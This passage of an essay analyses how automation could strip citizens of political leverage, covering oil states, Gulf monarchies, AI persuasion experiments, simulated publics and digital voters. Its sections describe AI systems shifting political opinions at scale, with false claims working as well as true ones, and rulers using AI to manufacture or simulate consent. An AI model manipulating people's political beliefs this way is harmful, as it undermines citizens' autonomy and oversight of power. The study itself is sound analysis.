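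Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after a war in which many of its soldiers had no vote. In 2024 the US federal government still got more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes. If machines did all the work, most of this money would have to come from their owners.

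The owners would then gain the leverage that ordinary taxpayers had lost. A finance minister who depended on a few hundred companies for tax revenue would take it seriously when one of them threatened to move its machines abroad. A government that owned the machines wouldn't need taxpayers.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police limit a government because they may become disloyal if it harms their families and neighbours too badly, and because individuals can refuse an order. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. Police and soldiers stood ready to stop them, but nobody gave the order to attack, and the government fell within weeks.

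East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people in the country. AI could watch far more people with far fewer staff, and autonomous weapons might fire without a soldier's agreement. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with these tools could often predict a protest and break it up before it had any effect.

Guards would be the first to lose leverage to automation, and they haven't always used it to help the public. In AD 193, Rome's imperial bodyguard sold the throne to Didius Julianus for 25,000 sesterces a man, then abandoned him about two months later. Some people would welcome automated police who don't take bribes and automated soldiers who can't stage a coup. But guards have also sided with crowds, and machines would do so only if somebody had designed them to refuse unlawful orders.

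Officials have a quieter influence, because they decide how strictly to apply a rule, delay orders they think are foolish and sometimes tell journalists what is going on. AI systems could apply rules more consistently and at any hour, and Kulveit and colleagues think people might get better public services and less petty corruption. But they also expect decisions to become harder to question, because laws could become too complicated for people to understand without AI.

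Cheap administration also makes willing obedience less valuable. Suppose a tax office has 100,000 taxpayers, and it costs $500 to investigate each one who cheats. If 2% cheat, the office spends $1 million. If people lose respect for the government and 20% cheat, it spends $10 million. Keeping people's respect would therefore save the government $9 million, not counting unpaid tax. If AI can investigate each case for $5, it would save only $90,000.

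Even a government that values its citizens' influence might automate these functions. Kulveit and colleagues point to competition between countries, since a state that relied on human soldiers and planners could fall behind one that didn't.

These changes depend on the machines doing what the ruler wants. Kulveit and colleagues include this condition when they write that AI systems, unlike human officials, wouldn't build up power of their own "if successfully controlled". A ruler who couldn't trust his machines would again have to worry about the loyalty of his guards, but the public would gain leverage only if the machines took its side.

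### What the threat of unrest is worth

People who have no work to withhold can still block roads, damage power lines or storm a palace. Here too, the cost of preventing unrest limits the concessions they can win. If unrest would cost a ruler 100 and human police could prevent it for 60, citizens can win concessions worth up to 60. If automated police could prevent it for 5, citizens can win only up to 5.

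The police may also refuse to act. If the chance of that is one in four, the ruler pays 60 for them and still faces an expected loss of 25 from unrest. It is then worth the ruler giving citizens up to 85 to keep the peace.

| Situation | Cost of unrest | Cost of policing | Chance that policing fails | Most that citizens can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable human police | 100 | 60 | 0% | 60 |
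| Human police who may refuse | 100 | 60 | 25% | 85 |
| Human police, after machines have replaced workers | 20 | 60 | 25% | 20 |
| Automated police | 100 | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| Automated police that sometimes fail | 100 | 5 | 10% | 15 |

The third row assumes that 80 of the original 100 came from strikes and lost work. Once machines do the work, a general strike does the ruler no harm, and only property damage and the risk of overthrow remain. So citizens would lose much of their leverage even if the police were still human.

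New technology could also make unrest more damaging. An economy that runs on data centres and long power lines may be easy to sabotage, and rebels could have their own drones and AI systems. Hume's claim that force lies with the governed might remain true if ordinary people owned a large share of the machines that could fight. But the government would have good reason to stop them from owning such machines, and protesters usually want to keep living in their country, which gives them a reason not to wreck it.

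Rulers may also have scruples. A ruler who would be ashamed to send armed drones against a crowd will concede more than the table suggests, just as an owner might support her neighbours out of decency.

### Foreign governments and rivals at home

A government that other countries recognise can borrow, sign treaties and use the country's money abroad. Britain stopped recognising Nicolás Maduro as president of Venezuela in 2019, saying his re-election had been unfair. His central bank then couldn't withdraw more than $1 billion worth of gold held at the Bank of England.

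Recognition would still have value after automation, because governments would still want access to foreign land, minerals and technology. But losing the gold didn't bring Maduro down, and governments often recognise dictators who clearly control their territory. This protection also depends on other countries continuing to care about elections, and their governments might care less once they no longer depended on their own voters.

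Legitimacy also matters because powerful people need to agree on who is in charge. In February 1981, armed police took over Spain's parliament, and a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. Most other commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos telephoned them and then went on television in uniform to oppose the coup, which collapsed the next day. His speech mattered less for its argument than because it let each commander know that the others had also heard the king oppose the coup.

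Hume writes that a ruler's power may rest on what each person assumes others think, and that it is secure if the right opinion prevails among "those who have the force in their hands". Once those people are the owners or controllers of machines, they may need only one another's agreement.

Elections are one way to reach such an agreement. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in a 1999 essay that rivals for power could avoid bloodshed just by tossing a coin, if both expected to do better by accepting the result than by fighting. Voting has the further advantage of showing how many people are on each side, which gives some idea of who would win a fight.

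Suppose two rivals want an office worth 100 to each of them, and each would lose 30 in a fight, whoever won. The stronger one has a 70% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 70 − 30 = 40 to her and nothing to the weaker one. A coin toss is worth 50 to each, so they both prefer it. If the stronger one had an 85% chance, fighting would be worth 55 to her and she would refuse the coin toss. But she would accept an election she was 85% likely to win.

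Automation could upset this arrangement in two ways. If robots do the fighting, a vote no longer shows which side would win a war. And if each side loses only 5 by fighting, because neither risks its own people, a side with a 60% chance of winning expects 55 from fighting and would again refuse the coin toss. Elections seem most likely to last where several groups control powerful machines, none of them is confident of winning, and a war could ruin them all.

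Voters would benefit from such elections even if they had nothing else to withhold, because candidates would have to offer them something. However, rivals might agree to let 100 machine owners vote instead of 50 million citizens. The existing system's main advantages would be that everyone already knows the rules and that a large electorate is harder to bribe. To keep it, the rivals would give up no more than those advantages were worth to them. They might also keep elections but reduce what gets decided by vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and how to write them, so that voting would continue but matter less.

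### States that live on oil

No government has yet done without human soldiers and officials, but some have needed little of their citizens' taxes and work. Political scientists call these rentier states because they live on rents, meaning income from something such as oil that sells for much more than it costs to produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) uses a definition by the economist Hazem Beblawi that nearly describes an automated economy. In a rentier state, money from abroad goes directly to the government. Few people help to generate it, and most only distribute or spend it.

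Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted a country's score on a 0–10 scale of democracy five years later. He allowed for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as dependent on it as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola by 1.5 points. Exporters of metals and other minerals also scored lower, but crop exporters didn't. Crops bring governments less money and employ many more people.

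Oil seemed to matter less in richer countries. Ross estimated that a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people would lower the country's score by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. This is somewhat reassuring for rich democracies. But the oil would be worth only $500 per person, or about 6% of income in the richer country, whereas machines would eventually produce nearly everything.

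Ross also tested possible reasons for the effect. Governments with oil can tax people lightly, so fewer people demand a say in government spending. These governments can also buy support or pay for repression. When Ross allowed for how much governments relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. Allowing for government spending or military spending reduced it by only 6 or 7%. So taxes seem to be part of the explanation, but most of the effect remained. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

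A country with oil may be undemocratic for some other reason, such as its colonial history. Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing each country with itself over time. When Ross tried this, his result for oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo used the approach on a much larger scale in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), with data going back to 1800. They found no evidence that resources made countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

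*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profit until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it.

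The size of the effect is uncertain. If Andersen and Ross date the change to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over the next five years. If they date it to 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. By their estimate, oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, so other factors mattered more.

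Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* supports their account of the timing. Dictatorships publish less data than democracies, and most studies drop countries and years with missing data. Lall used statistical methods to fill the gaps and repeated seven earlier studies. Ross's original result disappeared, but the other studies now tended to show that oil had hindered democracy since the nationalisations. Lall also found that oil money destabilised democracies after 1980, while Andersen and Ross cite research that found no average effect on democracies.

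Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) traces the apparent worldwide pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) finds no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and political rights. But *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013), which combines the results of earlier studies, finds a negative link overall, though it varies a lot between regions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, note that there is more agreement that oil helps existing dictatorships survive.

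Other evidence comes from countries whose oil began to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries in which production had fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in this period, so that count is weak evidence on its own. But after 15 years, democracy in the countries studied had also risen by about 9 percentage points more than the general trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests increased. The rise in democracy was largest among the biggest producers that peaked after 1980, although there were only six of them.

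A natural experiment in Brazil gives cleaner evidence of how oil money can help politicians stay in office. The rules for sharing offshore oil royalties give some towns more than others, almost at random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, find that the extra money helped mayors win re-election where political institutions were weak. They had predicted this because politicians can more easily buy support with public money in such places.

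Together, the studies make it likely that money from outside the working population helps some governments resist their citizens, but the effect is modest and depends on existing institutions. Norway, a major oil exporter, has remained democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil and it still taxes its people's work. Full automation would reduce governments' dependence on their citizens more than oil has in most of these countries, because it could also replace police, soldiers and civil servants.

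The nationalisations suggest that it matters who receives the income from machines. If private companies kept most of it, the government would still have to bargain with them for taxes, but if the government kept most of it, its position would be more like that of the oil states after the 1970s. Any public fund meant to pay everyone a share of the profits from AI carries this risk, and citizens would be secure only if the government couldn't keep the money for itself.

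### Why the Gulf monarchies pay their citizens

The governments of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hardly need their citizens' taxes or work, yet they treat their citizens generously. None of them taxes citizens' wages, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Many citizens have well-paid government jobs, along with free health care and help with housing.

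In early 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, these governments became even more generous. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, officially to mark national anniversaries. Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion of spending, or nearly $7,000 per citizen. The timing suggests that both governments thought it worth paying to keep people content, even though they did not need their citizens' taxes.

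Citizens got money but little power. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants they had once relied on for money. Many of the merchants became rich from the oil boom but lost their say in government, much like the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kuwait did keep an elected parliament with more influence than its neighbours' assemblies, but the emir suspended it in 2024.

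The foreign workers got none of the payments in 2011, although these economies would have stopped without them. The governments could deport any who protested and hire others. The rulers paid citizens because they couldn't easily send them away and needed some of them as soldiers and officials, not because the citizens were useful as workers.

How governments spent the money supports this explanation. Saudi Arabia's plan included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. Later in 2011, Qatar raised the pay of civilian state employees by 60% and that of military officers by 120%. Saudi Arabia also recruits its National Guard partly from tribes with old ties to the royal family, so treating those tribes well also secures soldiers. Automated forces would remove this reason for paying people.

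Bahrain gives an idea of what might happen then. Its rulers are Sunni Muslims and most of its citizens are Shia, and it has long recruited Sunni foreigners into its police and army. These recruits have few ties to the people they police, which makes them the closest existing equivalent to machines. In February 2011 the government offered each family about $2,700, but the protests continued. A month later, some 1,500 soldiers and police arrived from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the government crushed the protests. Bahrain also has much less oil money than its neighbours, which is another possible reason it relied on force.

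Family ties also matter. Michael Herb, a political scientist, argued in *All in the Family* (1999) that several Gulf monarchies survived because the ruling families filled the most important ministries with relatives, who then had good reason to defend the family's rule. In an automated economy, rulers might still want to look after their relatives, but they would have less need for trusted cousins to command the army. Even if kinship continued to protect the family and its allies, it would do little for other citizens.

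Outside protection is harder to judge, because it has sometimes given citizens leverage. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the ruling family fled and needed foreign armies to restore it. That October, the family met prominent Kuwaitis in the Saudi city of Jeddah and promised to bring back the constitution. The Kuwaitis backed the family's return, which helped it show the world that it still represented the country. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992. If small states could defend themselves with machines, their rulers would no longer need foreign protection, or their citizens' backing to help secure it. If they had to rent the machines from a larger country, they would still need a protector, but it might not care what their citizens thought.

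The payments of 2011 were also cheap for such rich governments. Kuwait's cash grant cost about $4 billion, no more than a few weeks of its oil revenue. Rulers made far richer by machines could keep everyone comfortable with an even smaller share of their income, and some might do so out of habit, religious duty or affection. Their citizens could live very well, but they would have little power over a ruler who decided to stop paying.

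## Whether machines could supply legitimacy

A ruler with automated police and tax collectors would need much less from his citizens, but he might still want them, his officials and foreign governments to believe that he had a right to rule. AI could help him win that belief, or its practical benefits, while he offered citizens little in return. He could use it to govern so well that few people minded having no say, or to persuade them to approve of him. He could also consult a simulated public in place of the real one, or give AI systems the vote.

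### Rule justified by results

Trammell expects the use of human judges, jurors and legislators to be temporary. He thinks societies that keep people in these jobs after AI can do them better will fall behind, because better-run systems will outcompete them. If he is right, people's wish to be governed by people might delay automated government but not prevent it.

Some philosophers already argue that unequal political power is justified if it produces better results. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, would give as many people as possible a vote but weight each vote by the voter's competence, because he expects this to produce better outcomes than democracy does. By the same reasoning, an AI system that understood economics and medicine better than any citizen might have a claim to outvote them all.

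Trammell's argument depends on what societies compete over. An AI court that settled commercial disputes in an afternoon might attract businesses from a country where such disputes took two years. But competition rewards whatever makes a state rich or hard to conquer, and in a fully automated economy that may have little to do with how most people live. The winning state could be excellent at building machines and indifferent to its citizens, who would have no reason to think its results justified its rule.

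Only a minority of people say they want AI in charge. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a European survey in which 25% favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In another study, more than 60% approved of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" candidate received 4,013 votes in 2018 but 516 in 2022.

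Experiments also suggest that people accept AI more readily as an adviser to politicians than as a replacement for them. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 Germans to judge a process for choosing wind turbine sites with or without AI support. They based their design on a 2019 experiment in which 572 members of a German survey panel each read that the European Union's budget was set by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by politicians choosing among the AI's proposals. The table compares each arrangement involving AI with purely human decisions on scales from 1 to 5.

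| What people rated | EU budget: AI alone | EU budget: politicians choosing among AI proposals | Wind turbines: officials with AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence on the decision | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.23 lower |
| Fairness of the process | 0.35 lower | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Likelihood of achieving its goals | 0.22 lower | no clear difference | no clear difference |
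| Acceptance of the decision | 0.35 lower | no clear difference | no clear difference |

People didn't expect AI to get better results on its own, although the researchers had predicted they would. But they were judging a description, and years of visibly good decisions might change their minds. The differences are also fairly small, partly because people already felt shut out. They rated citizens' influence at only 1.90 out of 5 when EU politicians decided alone. In the wind turbine experiment, the human process included a citizens' council, which isn't a routine part of planning, so people may have objected more to the council's absence than to the AI.

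Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that reading about the benefits of AI can raise people's trust in government while making them feel less in control. About 1,200 people in Britain read about tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the description stressed the benefits of AI, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but the feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.50. Some participants also read that the government was becoming dependent on AI and losing its human expertise. They trusted the government less than people who had read about human officials did, and 82% of them felt a lack of control, compared with 45%. A fully automated government would depend on AI in this way, so the second result is probably the better guide to how people would feel about one.

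A ruler who relied on results for his legitimacy would still have to satisfy people, much as the Gulf monarchs try to. That would give citizens some leverage as long as he needed their approval and they could tell when he was failing. But he might find it easier to change what they believed about the results than to improve the results.

### Consent produced by persuasion

In experiments, a few minutes of conversation with AI can shift political opinions more than advertisements or human persuaders do. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Models told to supply plenty of facts moved opinions by nearly 11 points out of 100, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our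 political beliefs*, while professional video advertisements typically move them by about 4.5. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Opinions of candidates seem harder to move in some countries than in others. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people about 10 points towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

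In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) pitted AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes, but AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Its advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

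When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to almost nothing. So a ruler who relied on AI persuasion would have to keep repeating it.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. A ruler might therefore use AI both to win over doubters and to get existing supporters to rally in public, which would make his support look more active than it was.

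These participants were paid to talk to an AI, whereas citizens might refuse to. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain to judge political outreach by a person or a chatbot. People found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that a model persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. A ruler might avoid both problems by influencing an assistant that people already used for recipes and homework and didn't associate with him.

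The public's belief in a ruler can constrain him only if it depends on what he does. Imagine that hospitals get worse in a country of 50 million people, and the government could win back support by spending $5 billion on them. If a monthly AI conversation with every citizen worked just as well and cost 10 cents each time, the government could win back the same support for $60 million a year. The most it would need to spend to regain support would fall from $5 billion to $60 million, and the hospitals would stay bad.

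Persuasion would rarely be such a good substitute, because patients know how long they waited and the government's opponents could use AI too. It would work better if the ruler controlled which AI systems people could use or what those systems would argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the debating study that AI companies could gain the same power by deciding which positions their models will defend.

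People who still support their government after hearing its critics may turn against it if it treats them badly, so their support gives them some leverage. But if a ruler can restore their support whenever it slips, they have almost no leverage, even if they all sincerely approve of him.

### Simulated publics

A government might not try to change people's opinions if it could rely on predicting them instead. Researchers already ask language models to answer surveys as particular people would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model that answered survey questions in each person's place. Its answers matched the person's own 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81% of the time, so the model reproduced their answers about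 85% as accurately as they did themselves.

Models simulate people less accurately when given less information about them. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT only brief descriptions of people in a large American election survey. Its average answers were close to the real ones but varied less from person to person, and the same prompt gave different results three months later. Newer models may have reduced these errors.

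Simulated citizens can also agree too readily. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for AI. Every discussion ended in agreement at the earliest possible round. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget instead.

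Errors about individuals don't necessarily change a collective decision. *Generative AI voting* emulated voters in three US elections and in a city's vote on local projects, and found that fair collective choice can withstand the models' biases and inconsistencies. But errors that favor one side can change the result. In a referendum where 480 of 1,000 citizens would vote yes and 520 would vote no, a model that is wrong about 15% of each group predicts 486 yes votes and gets the result right. Another model, wrong about 5% of the yes voters and 25% of the no voters, is almost as accurate overall, but it predicts 586 yes votes, so the measure passes even though most citizens oppose it. A government could therefore get the result it wanted by choosing which model to use.

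Even a perfect forecast wouldn't be consent. If you correctly predict that a friend would lend you his car, he still hasn't lent it to you. A citizen can vote no for a reason that occurred to her yesterday, or to punish a government that takes her vote for granted, but only if the government asks her.

Like the Spanish king's broadcast in 1981, an election result is public, so a heavy defeat lets a government's opponents see how many others agree with them. Only the ruler sees a private forecast, and it may reduce what he concedes. If he knows only that preventing a revolt will take concessions worth between 40 and 60, he may concede 60 to be safe, but a simulation showing that 40 is enough would let him keep the other 20.

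AI agents that citizens control themselves are more promising. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes a system in which each citizen has an agent that she can adapt to her preferences and habits and that might vote for her. Anthis and colleagues tested a related idea by having 746 Americans help divide budgets for AI safety. Participants joined a discussion with four AI agents, let an agent interview them and speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for having an agent speak for them and 6.1 for the single AI. They rated the first two methods about equally fair.

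People who took part in person still talked to machines, so the experiment doesn't show how agents compare with a discussion among people. Participants were evenly split on which of those they would prefer. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify people's input, not to replace it.

Agents might also give some citizens more say than others. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when told to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on four rival models. A citizen who uses an agent can still give or refuse her own consent as long as she can instruct, overrule and dismiss it. If the government supplies the agent and she never checks what it does, she isn't much better off than someone whose vote the government predicts.

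### AI systems as voters

A ruler could also seek consent from AI systems in good faith. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman write that some digital minds might be sentient or have other grounds for claiming political status, though rules made for humans might not always suit them. If such minds lived under a government's laws, denying them the vote could be a serious injustice.

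The difficulty is that software is easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could soon vastly outnumber people, and that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle those minds to political control. That control would extend to property rights and the benefits that people without wages might live on.

In a hypothetical country of 10 million voters, 6 million oppose a plan to cover farmland with solar panels and 4 million support it. A digital citizen who supports the plan makes 3 million copies of itself a week before the vote. If each copy can vote, the plan passes by 7 million votes to 6 million. At $5 per copy, changing the result would cost $15 million.

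Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share a vote with them. The digital citizen and its 3 million copies would then have one vote between them, and the plan would fail. This seems fair for copies that exist only to win an election, but it is harder to defend if the copies then live separate lives for twenty years, because 3 million individuals with different jobs and opinions would still share one vote.

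A government could limit copying instead, but this would restrict a freedom that people would expect to have when deciding whether to have children. A limit might also only delay the problem. If 1 million digital voters increased by 10% a year, they would outnumber 10 million human voters within 25 years.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about robots that gain legal rights, people become a minority of the electorate in some places. Governments there could still need their voters' consent, but they could get it without winning over any humans. Human voters would then lose their leverage even if nobody abolished or rigged elections.

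People who lose a vote may accept the result if they think the process was fair and expect to win at other times. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could help losers accept a decision. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and some of the 181 participants explored them in an interactive display. Those who used the display rated decisions as more legitimate than the other participants did, although every decision went against what they wanted. This is encouraging for disputes among fellow citizens. But a permanent human minority would lose whenever its interests conflicted with those of the machines, and hearing the machines' perspective might not make that acceptable.

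Shulman and Bostrom propose protecting people by creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold people's rights and privileges. They also ask whether engineering minds to guarantee their consent would be wrong. A ruler could use the same method just as effectively to create 20 million voters who adore him. In either case, people would depend on whoever designed the voters and on the voters' preferences not changing.

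### Whether only the governed can legitimate a government

A government claims a right to rule particular people, so it seems only those people can grant that right. If every adult in France voted to approve the government of Peru, Peruvians would have no more reason to obey it. AI systems that don't live under a government's laws are in the same position as the French voters, and a simulated Peruvian can't consent for a real one. Digital minds that did live under Peruvian law could consent for themselves. As citizens they might outvote the human Peruvians, but that would be different from consenting on their behalf.

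A ruler might reply that he doesn't need a right to rule, only what legitimacy would get him, such as obedience, revenue and recognition abroad. If machines enforce the law and their owners pay the taxes, he already has obedience and revenue. Foreign governments that want his country's minerals might accept a simulated consultation as an excuse to deal with him. Rivals for power might let a vote by machines settle who is in charge, as long as each expected the others to accept it.

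The objection is correct about whether people have a duty to obey, and it also matters in practice wherever the ruler depends on what people believe. If a farmer thinks the government stole the election, a million votes from machines won't persuade her to report a saboteur. The ruler's reply is correct about anything he can get without her help, and automation would greatly increase how much he can get that way.

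However, automated enforcement could also make human consent more valuable. Designers could build AI police to refuse unlawful orders. The police might, for instance, obey only a government that had won a recent election among human voters, with the count confirmed by independent observers. A ruler would then need people's votes to keep control of the police. Persuasion could still help him win those votes, but forecasts of opinion and copied voters could not replace them unless he deceived the machines or changed their rules. Citizens' leverage would therefore depend heavily on who wrote those rules and who could change them.

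## When being wanted gives people bargaining power

A ruler whose police obeyed only an elected government would badly want people's votes, but he might not have to offer anything for them. Before Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, landlords could find out how their tenants had voted and evict those who had chosen a candidate the landlord opposed. The secret ballot gave voters more bargaining power, even though it made their votes no more useful to candidates, because landlords could no longer check whether their threats had worked.

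Likewise, a song or an hour of sympathy gives the person who provides it leverage only if she can withhold it and nobody can take it from her by force. If many others can provide it too, the providers need to act together, or the buyer will go to whoever asks for least. If only a few people have anything worth withholding, their leverage may not help anyone else.

### Musicians who could not refuse to play

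Solomon Northup, a free man from New York State, partly supported his family by playing the fiddle. In 1841, while he was working as a circus musician, kidnappers sold him into slavery. His playing became famous in part of Louisiana, where his masters hired him out for balls on nearby plantations. He once received $17 in tips at one ball, an extraordinary amount (Lingold 2013, *Fiddling With Freedom*). Northup wrote that the violin spared him many days of field work and paid for shoes and tobacco. But during drunken binges, his master Epps made him play for hours in the middle of the night and forced the other enslaved people to dance.

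His talent made his life somewhat easier but didn't free him. He got out in 1853 because New York had a law for recovering free citizens from slavery, and an agent of the state went to Louisiana to find him.

Northup was one of many. *The Afro-American Fiddler* describes eighteenth-century advertisements for Black fiddlers who had run away or were for sale or hire. Any extra that a buyer paid for a musician went to the seller. Lingold suggests that the travel and tips may have helped some fiddlers escape, so their talent could benefit them mainly by giving them a way to leave.

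Russian nobles owned artists too. Mucha's *Artyści pańszczyźniani w Rosji* describes serfs who worked as painters, architects, actors and musicians before the abolition of serfdom in 1861. Some masters lent their serf actors to the imperial theatres, according to the historian Richard Stites. Praskovia Zhemchugova was a serf who sang in the Sheremetev family's private opera company. In 1787 she impressed Catherine the Great so much that the empress gave her a diamond ring, but she remained a serf until 1798, when Count Nikolai Sheremetev, who later married her, chose to free her.

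A family may very much want a nanny, but she can't use this to ask for better pay if her employer has taken her passport. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) cites an estimate that over 12.3 million people worldwide were in forced labour. About two-thirds of them worked for private employers in industries such as farming, mining and domestic service.

### When valuable work attracts more force

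Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that being more useful can even make things worse for people whom others can coerce. An employer decides how much to spend on means of coercion, such as guards, and offers a worker terms. If she refuses, she gets

ū − g,

where ū is what she could get elsewhere and g is the harm he can do to her before she gets away. Suppose she could get 60 elsewhere and he can do harm worth 50. She will then accept any terms worth more than 10 to her.

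An employer who can't use force has to reward good work, and the harder he wants someone to work, the more often he has to pay. Force lets him avoid these payments, so it is most useful to him when the worker's effort is worth most. In the model, more productive employers therefore use more coercion. Workers with worse alternatives also face more of it.

A shortage of workers doesn't necessarily help them. Some historians think serfdom declined in western Europe because the Black Death made workers scarce, but landlords in eastern Europe imposed more forced labour when the population fell there. In the model, a shortage increases coercion if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives.

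That result is worrying for a fully automated economy, where the price of human services might rise enormously, as in Trammell's first model, while machines leave the people who provide them with no other way to earn a living. Coercion is difficult today largely because it is illegal, and it would become easier if a government stopped enforcing the law or owners had automated guards.

Some human work is hard to get by force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the economist Stefano Fenoaltea's argument that coercion is relatively rare in work that requires care. A therapist who was terrified would probably not comfort patients much, for example. But Epps and the Sheremetevs did get music and opera by force, so this difficulty protects some kinds of human work much better than others.

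Powerful people can also take away workers' alternatives. After slavery ended in the British West Indies in 1838, freed people could farm small plots instead of working on sugar plantations. Dippel, Greif and Trefler model in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* how plantation owners could raise their profits by lobbying governments to evict and jail people who farmed land they didn't own. The planters closed off this alternative because they needed workers as much as ever.

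### What a pianist can charge

When neither side can use force, a simple formula describes the bargain. The seller gets what she could get elsewhere, plus a share of the gain from making a deal:

fee = her alternative + share × (most the buyer would pay − her alternative).

Suppose a hotel would pay up to $200 for a human pianist for the evening. One pianist has no income and could earn $10 by busking instead. She needs money tonight, so she can't hold out and gets only 20% of the $190 gain from the deal. Another has a guaranteed income and wouldn't give up her evening for less than $60. She can wait for a better offer, so she gets half of the $140 gain.

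| Who could play | Alternative | Share of the gain | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pianist with no other income | $10 | 20% | $48 |
| One pianist with a guaranteed income | $60 | 50% | $130 |
| Many pianists with no other income | $10 | 0% | $10 |
| Many pianists with guaranteed incomes | $60 | 0% | $60 |
| Many pianists who would happily play for nothing | $0 | 0% | $0 |

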